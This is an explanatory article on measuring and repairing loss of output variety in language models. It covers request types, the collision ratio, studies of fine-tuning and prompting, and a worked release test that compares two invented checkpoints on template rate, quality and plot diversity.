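A low diversity score is desirable for a factual question such as "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort requests into eight types according to what, if anything, should vary between responses.

| Type of request | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
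| One right answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Many right answers | Name a Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The option |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors has 196? | The method |
| Open design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
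| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Plot, tone, genre and so on |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The view |

To check these distinctions, 22 people judged whether 105 pairs of answers were meaningfully different. Half saw the definition for each type of request and half did not, and the two groups largely agreed. Model judges given the definitions had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the group that had not seen them, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance. For creative writing, the judges' correlations were lower, at 0.67 to 0.87, compared with 0.79 for embedding distance, and each type of request had only 15 pairs. A developer who cares about stories should have people check some of the model judge's decisions.

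Variety of method can matter even when a question has only one correct answer. *PRISM* (2026) argues that a model has less to learn from during reinforcement learning when its samples keep following the same approach.

Once it is clear what should vary, the amount needs a target. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare how often two answers match in the model's output and in the population it should resemble. If answer a has probability p(a), two independent answers match with probability

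C(p) = Σ p(a)²

and the collision ratio is

R = C(model) / C(target)

An R of 1 means the right amount of variety, a higher R means too little, and a lower R means too much. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. Two people then give the same answer 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time. A model that chooses A 98.3% of the time, as the RLHF optimum does at β = 0.1, gives the same answer twice 97% of the time, so R is 0.97 / 0.52, or about 1.9. A model that chooses each answer half the time has an R of 0.96. But a model that chooses A 40% of the time and B 60% has an R of exactly 1, so the ratio doesn't show whether the model favours the same answers as people.

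Skobelev and colleagues asked four small instruction-tuned models to answer three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth started close to the human level of 1. They then fine-tuned all four on real survey responses. After about 3,000 examples, every median was within 10% of 1. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio further from 1. On one survey, the best-calibrated model's ratio rose to 2.2 before it recovered.

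On programming problems, the same models started with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64 and again moved toward the target of 1. The human programs had all passed the problem's tests, but the models' programs only had to parse as Python. Some of the excess variety may therefore have come from wrong programs, which is another reason to check quality first.

The variety of human answers is the obvious target for simulated survey responses. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) points out that when people's values differ, a model with uniform outputs can represent only part of the population. Human variety is a poor target for questions that people often get wrong. For fiction, the variety among human writers is a useful minimum, and a model can exceed it without harm if all its stories are good.

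### Suppressed or erased

If a model has lost variety that users need, the remedy depends on whether it can still produce the missing answers. Training has suppressed an answer if the model rarely gives it in response to an ordinary request but readily gives it when prompted differently, and has erased the answer if no reasonable prompt produces it.

Verbalized Sampling and plain requests for a list both recover a good deal of variety, which seems to conflict with a result from Karouzos and colleagues. They removed Olmo 3 Think's written reasoning, recovered little variety except in summaries, and attributed the loss to the model's weights.

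Asking for a list tests whether the model can still produce alternatives, because the expected reply then contains several different answers. Removing the reasoning while still asking for a single answer tests whether the reasoning was making those answers alike. A model's single answers can stay alike without the reasoning even if it can list varied ones. For example, its weights may give one story most of the probability when a user asks for a story, but spread the probability over many when a user asks for ten.

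For short factual answers, the evidence suggests that variety is suppressed rather than lost. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, one answer covered only 6% of the valid answers that the test could count for simple questions. When GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could give up to 1,000 answers, they covered 91% to 98%, depending on the prompt.

The evidence for creative work is less clear. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the answers' embeddings more varied. With the strongest rewording, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted by idea. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled.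 The researchers did not measure whether the metaphors were still as good.

None of this shows that prompting restores the particular answers that training removed, because a list could be varied and still omit them. Lake and colleagues found that a base model with suitable examples can imitate a chat model closely, but that is the reverse of the question. A direct test would start with good answers from the base or SFT checkpoint that the finished model never gives in 100 single requests. The developer would then:

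1. Ask the finished model for lists of 20 answers and count how many of the missing ideas reappear.
2. Give it each idea that is still missing and ask it to develop that idea.

If an idea reappears in step 1, training only suppressed it. If the model no longer proposes the idea but still writes it well when given it, prompting for lists won't be enough. If the model writes the idea badly even when given it, the developer will probably have to retrain the model.

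A company can compensate for lost variety without relying on users by having the model list several ideas out of sight, pick one at random and write only that one. This requires extra computation on every request, and Jiang and colleagues argue that training should also preserve variety by default.

### An acceptance test

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests watching entropy, unique word sequences and the spread of rewards during training, and treating a fall in all three as collapse. A model that had learned to answer factual questions correctly could also show all three falls, since its answers would agree and all earn the top reward. A release test should instead set limits for each type of request before anyone sees the scores, and report template rate, variety of meaning and quality together.

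For a story-writing assistant, variety of meaning could be measured by a collision ratio for plots. Raters mark each story as acceptable or not, and the developer keeps sampling until each prompt has eight acceptable stories. The developer then labels the main idea of each story and counts the pairs that share one. If the eight stories split 5–2–1 among three ideas, 11 of the 28 pairs match, or 39%. If stories by eight human writers split 3–2–1–1–1, 4 of the 28 pairs match, or 14%. The ratio is the assistant's average rate over all prompts divided by the human average. Averaging first avoids dividing by zero on prompts where no two people had the same idea.

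Suppose that 12% of human stories contain at least one template from the developer's list, and that 15% of human pairs share an idea. Two invented checkpoints, trained from the same SFT model, give these results:

| | Limit | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories with a template | At most 18% | 14% | 31% |
| Acceptable stories | At least 85% | 93% | 89% |
| Pairs that share an idea | – | 45% | 18% |
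| Collision ratio against people | At most 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Factual questions answered correctly | At least 90% | 94% | 93% |

Neither checkpoint passes. A's plots vary too little, with about the variety of 2.2 equally common ideas (1/0.45), compared with 6.7 for the human writers. A developer who checked only quality and templates would still release A, because it has the better stories and few stock phrases. B's plots are more varied, at 5.6, but nearly a third of its stories contain a template. The factual questions have no minimum for variety, because a model that always gives the right answer should repeat itself.

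More prompts make these verdicts more certain. With one story from each of 500 prompts, the margin of error on A's template rate is about 3 points, so 14% is safely under the limit. With 200 prompts, the margin would be nearly 5 points, too wide to tell whether A is under the limit.

The two checkpoints need different repairs. For A, the developer should first ask for lists of plots. If the listed plots have a collision ratio below 1.5, choosing a plot from a hidden list may be enough. Otherwise, the developer should find the training stage at which the plots narrowed and change its data or objective. For B, the developer should add preference pairs that reject its templates in favour of equally good wording. Since those pairs could also narrow B's plots or lower its quality, the retrained checkpoint has to meet every limit again.
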